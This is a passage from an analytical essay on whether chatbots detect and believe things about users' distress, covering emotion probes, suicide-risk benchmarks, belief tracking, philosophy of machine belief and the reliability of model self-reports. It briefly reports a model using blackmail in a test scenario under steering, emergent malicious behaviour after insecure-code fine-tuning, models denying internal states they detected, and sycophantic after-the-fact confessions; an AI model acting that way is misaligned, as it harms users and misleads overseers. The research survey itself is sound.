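Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a separate representation of the user's emotion, using dialogues in which the human's and the assistant's emotions varied independently. They found one set of directions for the emotion of whoever is speaking and a second, nearly unrelated set for the emotion of the other speaker. While the model writes its reply, the second set represents the user's emotion.

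Neither set of directions is specific to users or assistants. The researchers found very similar directions when they renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", and when they presented the dialogue as a story. The model seems to process its user's feelings with the same mechanisms it uses for fictional characters. This fits case C, in which the model cannot distinguish the novelist from her character.

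The researchers also looked for a direction that tracks one person's emotion throughout a conversation, even when the emotion is not relevant to the current sentence. They trained a classifier to recognise 15 emotions, including ones that a speaker was hiding. It identified hidden emotions 76 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent by chance. But in ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

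Instead, the model seems to retrieve the emotion when it becomes relevant. In one test, a user says that her marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the later layers, the "happy" direction was less active in the "really hard" version even during that description, and the difference was still pronounced just before the reply. The model can do this through attention as long as the earlier sentence is in the context.

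In the behavioral experiments, shifting the model's activations along the story-based emotion directions changed which activities it preferred and how often it used blackmail in a test scenario. This shows that the directions affect what the assistant does, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses its representation of the *user's* emotion, because the story-based directions mostly match the directions for the current speaker's emotion.

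### Suicide risk compared with clinicians

In a crisis, a chatbot needs to recognise more than a user's emotions. A user can be desperate without being suicidal, or calm because she has made a suicide plan.

Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings in automated suicide risk*, tested the classification of suicide risk on 100 transcripts from krisenchat, a German crisis service for young people. Four trained raters from the service's suicide prevention unit scored each transcript on a checklist of 16 risk factors. Their scores put 25 users at each of four levels of risk. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, then scored the same checklist, with or without a few worked examples in its instructions.

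| Level of risk | Missed, with examples | False alarms, with examples | Missed, no examples | False alarms, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 8% | 7% | 51% |
| Moderate | 58% | 33% | 75% | 37% |
| High | 52% | 30% | 95% | 7% |
| Very high | 69% | 8% | 94% | 0% |

"Missed" is the share of users at a given risk level whom the model put at a different level, and "false alarms" is the share of users at other levels whom it wrongly put at that level. The model may have missed a user at very high risk by classing them as high risk rather than low. But without examples, it classed about half of the users who were not at low risk as low risk.

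Some of its errors were failures of basic logic. In one answer, the model wrote that the patient had confirmed having a plan for suicide, then concluded that she had expressed no current suicidal thoughts.

The set-up may have understated the model's ability. For each question, the software gave it only the five passages that seemed most relevant, each 500 tokens long. The typical user at very high risk had written 370 messages, so the model may never have received the decisive message. Mixtral is also an old model, so these figures are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

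Clinicians miss many cases too. Thomas and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which GPT-4 identified 62 percent of suicide plans and clinicians identified 53 percent. But GPT-4 also raised more false alarms. It was right in 60 percent of the cases it flagged, while clinicians were right in 70 percent.

Older models often had the most trouble judging intermediate levels of suicide risk. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review, concludes that chatbots matched clinical standards fairly well when the risk was very low or very high, but failed at the levels between. Suicide risk also seems harder to detect than some other dangers. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* reports that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet had more trouble detecting it than partner violence or substance misuse in descriptions drawn from people's own experience.

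### Current models and indirect signs

In most of these tests, someone asks the model to assess a text. Chatbot users don't normally ask for an assessment, and they may reveal the danger slowly or only hint at it. Newer tests therefore simulate whole conversations. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians created simulated users with four levels of suicide risk. Some of these users state their risk openly, while others disclose very little.

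The largest such test is *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), which tested 33 models in 125 configurations, each on the same 200 simulated patients. Of these, 160 faced some combination of suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, and the other 40 faced none. GPT-4o played the patients in conversations of up to 20 turns, and in some of these the risk emerged gradually or indirectly. GPT-4o also graded the results, using a rubric the researchers had calibrated against clinicians' ratings of 151 conversations.

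The models averaged 99.8 out of 100 on clinical judgement. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 96, on the measure that combines judgement with exploration of the risk. Their makers have since released newer models. On this evidence, current chatbots can recognise and respond to a good deal of danger that a patient never states outright.

These scores are averages over many features of a conversation, so a score of 99.8 does not mean that a model misses only one patient in 500. The simulated patients may also be easier to read than real people. Vowels and colleagues checked the patients' realism by comparing their messages with 50 real conversations, and found a large overlap. But the original studies had excluded people at risk, so the comparison can't show whether the simulated patients hint at suicide in the way real ones do.

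Clinicians sometimes disagree with each other, so no model could agree with all of them. In K-Bench, two clinicians who rated the severity of suicide risk in the same conversation agreed only 66 percent of the time. Across all kinds of risk, they mostly disagreed about neighbouring levels, particularly high and imminent. They agreed much more often on whether a risk was present.

K-Bench tests whether a model picks up the risk that a patient expresses and deals with it properly. It doesn't test whether the model can predict what the patient will do, and Vowels and colleagues point out that no existing method predicts an individual's suicidal behaviour precisely enough. When someone says after a death that a chatbot recognised the danger, such a test could at most support the claim that the model recognised what the user had expressed.

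### From recognising to responding

Models differed much more in what they did about the risk. K-Bench scores "risk exploration", which includes asking how immediate the danger is, what makes it worse and what protects the patient. Scores averaged 80 and ranged from 22 to 93. Many weaker models wrote warm, supportive replies but left out essential questions.

Those questions matter a great deal in cases B and C, where the messages are identical. If the chatbot asks whether the user is thinking about killing herself, the novelist can explain that she is writing a scene, and the desperate user may answer truthfully. Either answer gives the chatbot information that it would not get by only responding kindly.

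In K-Bench, models did not reliably do better when they were told to act like a therapist or when they reasoned longer before replying. Therapeutic instructions raised the combined risk score in 24 of 61 comparisons and lowered it in 37, though a few weak models improved a lot. More reasoning raised the score in 9 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 21.

A model can also respond wrongly to signs of danger. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, 2025), 43 practising and trainee therapists assessed replies by OLMo-2-32b, an open model. The more signs of suicide risk a user gave, the less likely the model was to invite her to keep talking, which is the opposite of good clinical practice. Its replies varied with the signs, so it detected at least some of them, but it could still make a suicidal user feel dismissed.

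In other cases, the response hardly depends on the user. The review of chatbot safety describes a study in which models rated the risk of military veterans. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, however acute the case. This may have been good advice for a veteran in immediate danger, but, like "you are carrying a lot" in case D, it was not a response to his condition.

Experts do not always agree on what makes a good response. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies to people with serious mental health problems, and agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time. In difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, they found 52 percent fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

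*Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, another review, includes a test in which three chatbots rated possible replies to a suicidal person. All three rated the replies as more suitable than specialists did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored better than trained mental health professionals, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well as untrained school staff.

### Long conversations

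A long conversation can contain far more evidence about a user than a single message, but the model has to connect what the user said in different messages. A question about medicine doses may look harmless if the model ignores what the user wrote an hour earlier.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained over 95 percent reliable in long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. In May 2026, it reported further training on warning signs that emerge over time. In tests of long conversations, safe responses increased by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. When GPT-5.5 Instant had the safety summaries described above, which are notes from earlier conversations, the gains were 39 and 52 percent respectively.

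These gains are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 50 percent increase could mean that safe responses rose from 20 to 30 percent, or from 60 to 90 percent. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports both rates for a more recent comparison, in which OpenAI's newer models followed the company's safety policies in about 99 percent of replies during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86 percent for an earlier model.

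A rate per reply can hide the risk in a whole conversation. If each reply had an independent 1 percent chance of breaking the policy, a conversation with 100 replies would contain at least one bad reply with a probability of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Failures are probably not independent, since some conversations are much harder than others. They may be concentrated in fewer conversations than this calculation suggests, with repeated failures in each.

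K-Bench's 20-turn conversations were sometimes too short to test how well models follow up on risks. When several risks came up, a model might start asking about one, respond to another and reach the limit before it could return to the first. Vowels and colleagues recommend longer and repeated conversations to test whether models return to a risk they have set aside and reassess its severity.

### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

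OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one of these groups.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but doesn't update these percentages. If the earlier rate of 0.15 percent still applied, it would mean about 1.35 million people a week.

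The figure counts users whose conversations contain explicit indicators, whether or not they are in danger. It would leave out the user in case B, who only hints at her state, and could include someone writing fiction. OpenAI's estimate for messages also covers implicit signs and comes to 0.05 percent of all messages.

Because such conversations are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 0.15 percent of 100,000 users are at risk, which is 150 people. A detector catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It then flags about 143 users who are at risk and about 999 who are not. The chance that a flagged user is at risk is

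(0.0015 × 0.95) / (0.0015 × 0.95 + 0.9985 × 0.01) ≈ 0.125

So only one in eight of the detector's flags is correct. The error rates in this example are invented, but OpenAI describes the same problem with its own systems, where it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations.

A flag is still very informative. It raises the chance that a user is at risk from about 1 in 670 to 1 in 8, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 1 in 13,000. Whether 1 in 8 is good enough depends on how the flag is used, since about seven in eight flagged users are not at risk. Showing them a helpline does little harm, but sending the police to their homes could do a great deal.

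False positives can also inflate estimates of how common the problem is. Anyone who counted this detector's flags would conclude that 1.1 percent of users were at risk, more than seven times the true figure. This is one reason to treat the 0.15 percent as a rough estimate, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly.

For half of the flags to be right, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.14 percent of users who are not at risk. A second detector could also check every flagged conversation. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, 93 percent of users flagged by both would be at risk. But two detectors that process the same text tend to make the same mistakes. The novelist in case C would probably trigger both, and only information from outside that text, such as her answer to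 a question, could correct the error.

A company can also reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, though its warnings will then come later. In October 2026, the non-profit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, which can alert parents when a teenager discusses suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that the alerts often came late or not at all, and that only test accounts with weeks of conversation about such topics triggered them. OpenAI disputes the result, saying that linking the accounts of parents and teenagers can take hours and that much of the testing may have ended before the controls were fully active.

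### Recognising what a user believes

Distress often involves beliefs. If a user writes "I believe my family would be better off without me", a good reply takes her belief into account without agreeing with it. The model therefore needs to keep what she believes separate from what is true.

KaBLE, a benchmark that Suzgun and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether models can separate what a user believes from what is true. In one task, the user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where X is drawn from 500 true and 500 false statements. The model can answer "yes", "no" or "undeterminable". The right answer is always "yes", because the question is only about what the user believes. Suzgun and colleagues found that even capable models answered "no" more often when X was false.

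Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, repeated this task with ten open models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", the models were right 28 percentage points more often when the statement was true than when it was false. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", the models did 14 points better when the statement was false.

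Accuracy also depended on how confident users said they were. The five largest models were right at least 73 percent of the time when users said they were 0 to 80 percent confident. When users claimed to be 100 percent confident of something false, accuracy fell by 18 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model.

Nguyen and Salim attribute the errors to models misunderstanding the task and checking whether a statement is true instead of whether the user believes it. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and in 43 percent of a sample of these texts, the model mainly checked the facts. When the statement was false, models answered correctly 25 percent of the time after such a check and 76 percent of the time otherwise.

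To test the explanation, the researchers added an instruction that either required or forbade the model to check the facts. These are the shares of correct answers about false statements, averaged over the ten models:

| The user's words | No instruction | Must check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48% | 37% | 81% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33% | 25% | 62% |
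| "I am 80% confident" | 57% | 36% | 82% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69% | 61% | 81% |

One sentence of instruction corrected many of the errors, so the models could often report the belief even when they had failed to do so. The improvement may be partly because the instruction made the models more likely to say "yes", which is always the correct answer in this test. A fairer test would include questions whose correct answer is "no".

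The researchers did control for this in a separate experiment that reduced the attention the model paid to the statement while answering. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy about false beliefs from 59 to 71 percent. When asked whether the statements were true, the same model still rejected 80 percent of the false ones, down from 83 percent, so it had not simply become more inclined to say "yes". The other nine models improved little or not at all.

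A model's tendency to check facts is often useful. OpenAI gives an example of a user who believes that passing aircraft are stealing his thoughts. In the recommended reply, the model tells him that nothing can do this and also responds to his fear, dealing with the fact and the belief separately. In Allan Brooks's conversations, ChatGPT failed to separate the two and treated his belief in his theory as evidence that it was true.

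All of these questions come immediately after the user states the belief. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025), an experiment published on a personal blog, tested whether models still track the belief after the subject changes. It used simulated users who believed, disbelieved or were unsure about common claims, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. After revealing their view, the users talked about something else for three to six turns, then returned to the claim with a neutral question.

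A probe on the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, identified the user's view of a claim 82 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a classifier that used only word counts and about 33 percent for guessing. A separate probe could detect whether the claim was true, which suggests that the model represents the user's belief separately from the claim's truth.

The experiment then blocked attention from the last token to the message in which the user revealed her view. The accuracy of the probe for the user's belief fell to between 38 and 40 percent, even after retraining, while the probe for the fact stayed above 80 percent. So the model apparently retrieves the belief from the earlier message when the subject returns, rather than carrying it forward from turn to turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to do much the same with emotions. If that message drops out of the context, the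 model loses the information unless a later message or a saved note repeats it.

This finding also weakens the comparison with word counts. If the probe depends on the first message, it should be compared with a classifier given only that message. Such a classifier, using word counts alone, identified the user's view 86 percent of the time. The probe may therefore be detecting the user's phrasing, which the model retrieves several turns later, rather than her belief.

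Steering along the belief direction did not reliably change the model's replies. The directions for different claims had little in common, so the model may have no general direction for "the user believes this", at least at this size. By Harding's conditions, the experiment shows that the activations carry information about what the user believes, but not that the model uses this information when it replies.

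## Whether a chatbot has beliefs, and whether its own reports count

A thermometer carries information about a patient's fever, but it doesn't believe that the patient is ill. The activations that carry information about a user's distress might be no different. On most accounts, knowing something requires believing it, so anyone who denies that chatbots have beliefs has a short argument that they never know anything about their users:

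1. To know that a user is in distress, one has to believe that she is.
2. To believe anything, one needs X.
3. Language models lack X.
4. Therefore no language model knows that a user is in distress.

A few philosophers doubt that knowledge always requires belief, because a nervous student in an exam can give the right date while convinced that he is guessing. Most of the dispute about chatbots, though, is over what belief requires. The main candidates are meaning, aiming at truth, contact with the world, consciousness and stable dispositions.

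### Meaning and the aim of truth

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a language model's words mean nothing. If they are right, a chatbot can't use its words to express a belief. They imagine that Sita mistakes an object in a window for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else sees that the object is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that kind of bat. Most people would still judge that what she said is false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that her intention helps to fix what "bat" means, even when another reading is more natural. They extend the point to all words, because sounds and marks have no meaning of their own and could belong to any number of possible languages. They argue that a language model has no such intentions, so nothing settles what its words mean.

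Suppose a chatbot tells a user, "You're in a dark place." They hold that no fact determines whether this sentence is about her mood or the lighting around her. They accept that people can still gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from such text.

This argument is close to circular as a reason to deny that chatbots have beliefs, because it assumes that models lack intentions and similar attitudes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend that assumption separately. They argue that a system trained from start to finish to predict tokens could at most have implicit beliefs about how tokens correlate. Shanahan made a similar early argument that bare language models lack knowledge because all they do at bottom is predict sequences.

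Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that such arguments confuse a system's goal with how it achieves it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans came to track the truth about some things as a by-product. Predicting how a conversation continues may likewise be easier for a network that tracks whether the user is desperate, though this reply shows only that truth-tracking is possible.

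### Contact with the world, and consciousness

A model trained only on text has never encountered a bat, and some critics conclude that it can't have thoughts about bats. Millière and Buckner compare the problem to learning a language from a dictionary, where every word leads only to more words. They survey several answers. One is that a model's words inherit their reference from the people who wrote the training text, just as a person today can refer to Aristotle through a long chain of earlier speakers. Another, by Mollo and Millière, is that posttraining favours internal states that help make answers factually accurate, and so gives those states the function of representing the world, even if the model has no camera or body.

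When the subject is the user, both the objection about contact and the answer about posttraining are weaker. The woman in case B writes about her dog because she has given it away, so her situation helps cause her message, and the model has closer contact with that situation than it has with bats. But raters seldom know how a user really feels, so their ratings favour internal states that track how she seems from her text, and the novelist in case C seems desperate from hers.

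On another view, only a being capable of consciousness has beliefs. People keep their beliefs through dreamless sleep, so a belief need not always be conscious, but a defender of this view can still say that the believer must sometimes be conscious. There is no agreed test for consciousness in a language model. If this view is right, no evidence from logs or activations could establish that a chatbot believed a user was in danger.

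Chalmers avoids the problem by speaking of "quasi-beliefs". A system has them if one can interpret its behaviour as a believer's, whether or not it has beliefs in the full sense. This is enough for most disputes about chatbots. A family that asks whether the chatbot realised their daughter was suicidal wants to know whether it had the information and acted on it, which doesn't depend on whether it felt anything.

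### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

On a dispositional account, having a belief consists in having a certain pattern of tendencies. Someone who believes that her friend is miserable, for example, will call more often, drop the joke she had planned and not be surprised by tears. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, use the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's version, superficialism, on which anything with the right pattern has the belief, whatever mechanism produces it. Interpretationism, a closely related view, holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational.

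On both views, stability is what a model might lack. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions for having representations. According to Millière and Buckner, Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether these representations amount to beliefs, because a model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt.

Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured this instability in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher. They asked 16 questions about each case. Some asked for a probability or a decision, and others offered a bet or stated how bad each kind of mistake would be.

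If a model has a degree of belief about a case, a single number, z, should account for all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder assumed that the probability p of a given decision depends on z in a simple way:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β ln(z / (1 − z))

Here α and β are fixed for each question, and β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes the decision more likely. The researchers estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

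Herrmann and Levinstein had thought in 2024 that bets would reveal little about a model, since it can't receive the money and might not care about it. But GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models compared, made nearly the same decisions whether the question mentioned a bet, a probability or how bad an error would be. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would act on something described as a bet.

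These results support attributing beliefs in the interpretationist sense, at least about the kinds of facts tested, but none of the questions concerned the model's own user. Researchers could use the same test for beliefs about a user's distress. They would ask a model, in separate copies of a conversation, whether to mention a helpline, whether to postpone a demanding task and how likely the user is to be safe. If a single estimate of the user's distress explained all the answers, that would be good evidence that the model has a belief about the user.

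The mathematics of these decisions also shows why a single act is poor evidence of belief. Suppose that missing a user in danger is r times as bad as troubling one who is fine. The best policy is then to offer a helpline whenever the probability of danger is above

1 / (1 + r)

If r is 19, the threshold for offering a helpline is 5 percent. A chatbot that follows this policy will offer one even when it is 90 percent confident that the user is fine. Offering the helpline therefore doesn't show that the chatbot believed the user was in danger.

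Freedman and Toni found a looser pattern in smaller models. They had four models make choices, such as between two drugs that scored low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep taking them. Each model ran in two settings, with more or less reasoning before the answer. From 400 such problems, they estimated how much weight a model gave to each attribute, and these weights predicted 80 percent of its choices on new problems. But when they repeated a problem with the options or attributes in a different order, two of a model's answers agreed only 73 percent of the time. They call the result a weak form of superficial belief that holds only within this sort of decision.

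### Starting from what a chatbot visibly does

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. Answering a question, they argue, requires beliefs about the subject and an intention to respond, so anyone justified in saying that ChatGPT answers questions is also justified in saying that it has those beliefs and intentions. They reject the suggestion that people who describe ChatGPT this way are speaking loosely or pretending.

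They also identify two fallacies on the other side. One, much like the redescription fallacy, is to conclude that a language model is *just* a text predictor. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, but it is still worth a hundred dollars. The other is to treat mistakes as evidence that the model has no mind. Children make things up and give irrelevant answers, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. If this is right, hallucination doesn't prove that chatbots lack beliefs.

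A sceptic can reverse the main argument and say that ChatGPT doesn't really answer questions because it has no beliefs. Which version is more convincing depends on how sure we are that ChatGPT does answer questions. We can be fairly sure when the question is about the capital of France, since anyone can ask further questions about Paris and see whether the answers fit together.

Observations about users are far less secure. In case D, the chatbot tells a student that she is carrying a lot, as it tells nearly everyone, yet she would naturally say that it noticed how tired she was. Allan Brooks had an equally natural impression that ChatGPT was reporting his conversation to OpenAI, when it wasn't. So even if Cappelen and Dever are right that chatbots have beliefs, a fitting reply doesn't show that a chatbot had a particular belief about a particular user.

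### Four conditions for a belief about distress

Herrmann and Levinstein propose to look inside the network for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false and uses the mark to decide what to write. To count as belief-like, such a representation has to meet four conditions, each of which comes in degrees:

- Accuracy: on questions where one would expect the model to be right, the marks should mostly be right.
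- Coherence: the marks should be consistent with one another, so that a sentence and its negation receive opposite marks and a paraphrase receives the same one.
- Uniformity: one method should be able to read the marks on any subject.
- Use: the model should rely on the marks when it produces its output.

No single condition is enough to show that a chatbot has a belief. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann re-examined probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. The probes had been right more than 80 percent of the time on a set of common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, even after some training on other negations. The probes had detected something that happened to correlate with truth in the original data.

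Researchers can apply the same conditions to "this user is in distress". To check accuracy, they would compare the readings with the state of real users whom clinicians had interviewed. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, which starts with simple matters such as whether it is raining, rather than monetary policy. Tests of distress should likewise start with users who say plainly how they are, as in case A, so a mistake about the novelist in case C would not count much against the model.

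Coherence would require that a high reading for "she is in distress" come with a low reading for "she is fine", and that the reading stay the same whether the user writes "I can't cope" or "I'm not coping". Some models fail this even in their written answers, as Mixtral did with the patient who had a suicide plan. Uniformity would require the method to work whether the user's trouble is debt, grief or a violent partner, and also for unrelated claims about her, such as where she lives.

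Use is the hardest condition to test, because the right behaviour depends on what else the model is doing. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a model whether it is deceiving people or telling them the truth. A warmer tone would be weak evidence of use, since chatbots are warm to nearly everybody. It would be stronger evidence if raising the reading made the model ask whether the user was safe and stop suggesting an ambitious plan for her week, and lowering it had the opposite effects.

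Sofroniew and colleagues found a "desperate" direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that is reasonably accurate, at least in clear cases such as the man facing eviction. Steering along it changes what the model does, which is some evidence that the model uses it. But the direction represents desperation in fictional characters as well as users, and that is different from representing the sentence "this user is desperate" as true. A person can think vividly about despair without believing that anyone present feels it, and a network may be able to do the same. To show that the model has a belief about the user, researchers would have to show that it links desperation to the user and treats that link as a fact.

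### Which thing would have the belief

An actor playing a doctor can tell another actor "you are gravely ill" without believing it. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that Shanahan and colleagues described language models in 2023 as systems that can similarly role-play any of a wide range of characters. If so, "I'm worried about you" is a line that suits the part of a caring assistant, and it would be a mistake to attribute the worry to the network.

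A model that is playing a role still needs information. To play a doctor convincingly without a script, an actor has to keep track of which symptoms the patient has described, and a model playing a caring assistant has to keep track of the user in the same way. The comparison with role play is therefore more relevant to who has the belief than to whether the system has the information.

The network itself is a poor candidate for the thing that holds a chatbot's beliefs. Its weights are the same before and after a user writes that she is desperate, and copies of it are running in many other conversations at the same time, some with cheerful users. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rejects the network partly for these reasons. A particular chip is no better, because one conversation can pass through several data centres and one chip can process several conversations at once.

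The remaining candidates are tied to the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin favour the "virtual instance", which is one model running in one conversation, wherever the hardware is. Chalmers's thread can continue even if the model changes partway through the conversation. Birch rejects both because he thinks too little connects one step of a conversation to the next.

Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch with a description of the attention mechanism. As the model processes each token, it stores numbers that later tokens can draw on, so a great deal passes from one step to the next besides the words. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers with 8 sets of stored numbers in each, the prediction at token 101 can draw on

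8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

separate connections to the 100 earlier tokens, each of which carries 128 numbers. They think this counts against the thread view as well as against Birch.

How rich these connections are matters for whether there is a lasting believer. But the model computes all the stored numbers from the text, so they add no information about the user beyond what the text contains.

Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously two views on which the believer is a persona, meaning a character with stable traits. The believer might be the persona as it appears across many conversations, or only within one. Training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code can make it behave maliciously on unrelated subjects, as if it had taken on a different character, and researchers have found directions in the activations that correspond to such characters.

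Smolin and Wilder tested part of this debate by having two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case several times, and then asking each resulting copy repeatedly for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences in the reasoning the copies had written. Still, one copy's answers helped to predict another's. Beliefs about general matters therefore seem to belong partly to the model and partly to the individual conversation.

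Only something that has received a user's messages can have a belief about her mood tonight. "ChatGPT believed she was suicidal" is therefore best understood as a claim about one conversation. If a safety router sent some of her messages to a different model, the claim may be true of one model's replies but not the other's.

### Can a chatbot report what it had picked up?

Chatbots sometimes tell a user, "I could tell you were struggling." This statement is evidence only if it depends on what the model represented earlier. The model could also write it because it is a kind thing to say to someone who has just revealed that she was struggling.

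Models have some access to their own states. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that models could often estimate how likely their answers were to be correct. This result concerned confidence in answers, not a model's view of its user. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) summarises a 2025 finding by Binder and colleagues that models can predict their own behaviour better than other models can. Jack Lindsey found that strong models could sometimes detect that a researcher had inserted a concept into their activations. Other researchers found traces of such detection inside a model even when its written answer denied noticing anything, so a chatbot's denial of an internal state can be as misleading as a claim to have one.

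Martorell and Bianchi used questions closer to everyday ones about feelings. They had eight open models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, hold 100 conversations each with a simulated user. They trained probes to measure how happy, interested, focused and impulsive each model was, but they take no position on whether the models feel anything. After every reply, they asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation for a rating, such as "how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9". They then compared the rating with the probe's readings before and after the question.

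The ratings were only weakly related to the readings taken before the question. Even in the combinations of model and state where the two were reliably linked, those readings explained only 2 percent of the variation in the ratings. Readings taken after the question, just as the answer began, explained about 14 percent in the combinations where they were reliably linked to the ratings.

Asking the model about its feelings also changed the reading, typically by 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point after the user's real next message. A question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far, so the shift isn't specific to questions about feelings. Much of it may occur because activations respond to whatever the latest message is about, but the model is still answering from a state that didn't exist before the question.

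When Martorell and Bianchi steered a model along the direction for a state, the average rating for that state moved by 0.9 to 2.1 points as expected, so the ratings were not pure invention. But a rating was linked more strongly to the probe for its own state than to every other probe in only 9 of 32 combinations. A model's rating of itself also rose and fell with its rating of the user almost as much as with its rating of "the assistant". A rating of one party's mood may therefore largely reflect the general mood of the conversation.

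This study concerns the model's own states, so it doesn't directly show how well a model can report its earlier view of a user. The models were also small, and larger ones did no better at matching their ratings to the earlier readings. Whether this holds for the strongest chatbots is unknown.

### When the user changes halfway through

An informal experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, bears more directly on what a model can report about its view of a user. In its invented conversations, one person took over from another of a different age group, such as a mother from her child. The reading from a probe for age changed immediately if the new user announced the switch, and within about two turns on average if they didn't.

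In a separate test, the model had to state the user's age group, and it answered "child" for most users in every age group. It also did badly when it had to give a code word for the right group. Steering it towards the true age improved both kinds of answer. The improvement on code words is more informative because they were random letters, whereas steering towards "adult" might just make the word "adult" more likely.

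So the activations can carry an estimate of the user's age that the model fails to report. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe learned from invented conversations, and on conversations of that sort Garg's word counts did as well as probes. The model was also never asked whether its view of the user had changed. The experiment showed only that the readings changed and, separately, that the model was bad at reporting them. A model could revise its estimate of a user and keep no record of the earlier one except in what it had written.

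### Why a later confession is weak evidence

After a crisis, a user or a relative may ask the chatbot whether it had realised how bad things were. It may answer, "Yes, I could see that you were in danger, and I should have said something." But the question implies that the user was in danger, and the model also has the whole conversation in its context, including anything the user wrote after the disputed reply. It can use this information to find warning signs in the earlier messages that played no part in what it wrote at the time.

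People do this too, but they may also remember what they thought. A model can use the stored numbers from its earlier processing, or recompute them from the text. Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that the models used these numbers when they rated themselves. In a new chat, the numbers are not available, and the company may have replaced the model since.

Chatbots also tend to agree with what a question assumes, as the tests with false memories showed. A chatbot's confession to a grieving relative may be another example.

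One can put rough numbers on this. Suppose it is as likely as not that the model represented the danger when it replied. Suppose also that it would now say "yes" 90 percent of the time if it had, and 80 percent of the time if it had not. After a "yes", the probability that it had represented the danger is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

The confession raises the probability only from 50 to 53 percent. These figures are invented, but the rise will be similarly small whenever the model would probably have said "yes" anyway.

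A chatbot's explanation of why it gave a reply has the same weakness, even when the explanation comes immediately. When Freedman and Toni asked models which attribute had mattered most to a choice, the answer matched the attribute that best explained the choice 61 percent of the time. When the answer didn't match, removing the attribute the model had named changed its choice in 36 percent of cases, while removing the one inferred from its behaviour changed it in 59 percent. The explanations did contain some information, since models almost never named an irrelevant attribute and were right much more often when one attribute clearly outweighed the others.

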